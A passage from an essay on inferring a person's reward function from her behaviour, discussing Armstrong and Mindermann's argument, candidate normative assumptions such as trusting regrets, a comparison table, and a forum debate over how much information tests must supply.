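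Armstrong then points out a problem with his own example, which is that people sometimes express feelings they don't have, for instance when a beloved but formal relative has just given them the present. If the assumption holds only in some contexts, specifying those contexts takes a complicated description, and simplicity no longer helps. Shah had a related idea, that people would be glad to get rid of their biases if they safely could, but he also warned that people's actions may be a better guide than their words when the two disagree.

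It would help a lot to assume that Ann's regrets reflect her reward function. Suppose she is upset when she loses, and annoyed with herself when someone shows her that giving up the queen would have won. Under the zero reward function or the behaviour-encoding reward, she would have nothing to regret. Under the reverse of the behaviour-encoding reward, she would regret every move. If she wanted to lose, she would regret her wins. The replay planner could still be paired with the goal of winning, but this does no harm if the AI only needs her reward function.

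The table gives the result of each addition. "Excluded" means that the pair fails the condition or scores below the intended one.

| Addition | Replay pair | Greedy pair | Reversed greedy pair | Sign-flipped pair | Use of a time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance at the reward | Excluded, but the planner can return with another reward | Survives | Excluded | Excluded | None against these pairs |
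| Kosoy's measure | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Large, because it makes alternative policies expensive |
| One planner for many tasks | Excluded if the observer keeps some tasks back | Excluded if reward functions cannot share code | Excluded if reward functions cannot share code | Survives | Some, against perfect planners |
| Looking at how Ann decides | Survives if she plays by habit | Excluded | Excluded | Survives unless the observer knows what her brain signals mean | Almost none |
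| Trusting Ann's regrets | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Some, against accounts that need a huge search |

### How many assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann want to find a minimal set of normative assumptions and infer the rest from data. They want to assume little because an AI with a wrong model of what people want can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. They mention, as a promising first attempt, a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational person.

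Armstrong and the commenter who gave the kitchen-knife example also argued, under the repost of Armstrong's 2017 post, about how much one would have to assume. The commenter wanted to discard reward functions with simple tests, such as whether they favour making a sandwich over stabbing oneself. Armstrong answered that adding enough examples to reach the intended reward function would amount to "hand-crafting" it in full. The commenter replied that a single test discards large classes of reward functions, so every test lowers the proportion of harmful ones. They agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude many reward functions, but disagreed about whether such constraints could be enough to find a safe one.

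When Armstrong asked for explicit constraints, the commenter proposed a scoring rule based on examples of things people did and didn't do. A pair gains many points for predicting these correctly, and a few if the reward function gives higher scores to what people did. It loses many points for a complicated reward function but only a few for a complicated planner. The replay planner does very well under these weights, because it loses few points for containing Ann's entire policy and can be paired with a very short reward function that happens to favour most of her moves.

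The following estimate of how much information the tests need to contain is not from the thread. Suppose we go through all reward functions in order of length, starting with the shortest, and stop at the first that passes every test. If this is the intended one, then Ann's policy, the tests and a short search program together determine it. The tests must therefore supply roughly all the information in the intended reward function that the policy does not. If the policy lacks 2,000 bits of that information, three or four short rules cannot supply them, however many reward functions each rule discards.

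Armstrong is therefore right that the information has to come from somewhere, but people may not have to write it by hand. A few thousand yes-or-no answers about what Ann regrets could contain 2,000 bits. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, very little information is missing, because the shortest program for Ann's policy already contains her goal.

Armstrong's later version of the argument, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, relies on normative assumptions to supply the information that the policy lacks. But he thinks that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a simple reference to a collection to look through. Most of the missing information would then be in the collection, so the result would depend on what somebody chose to put in it.
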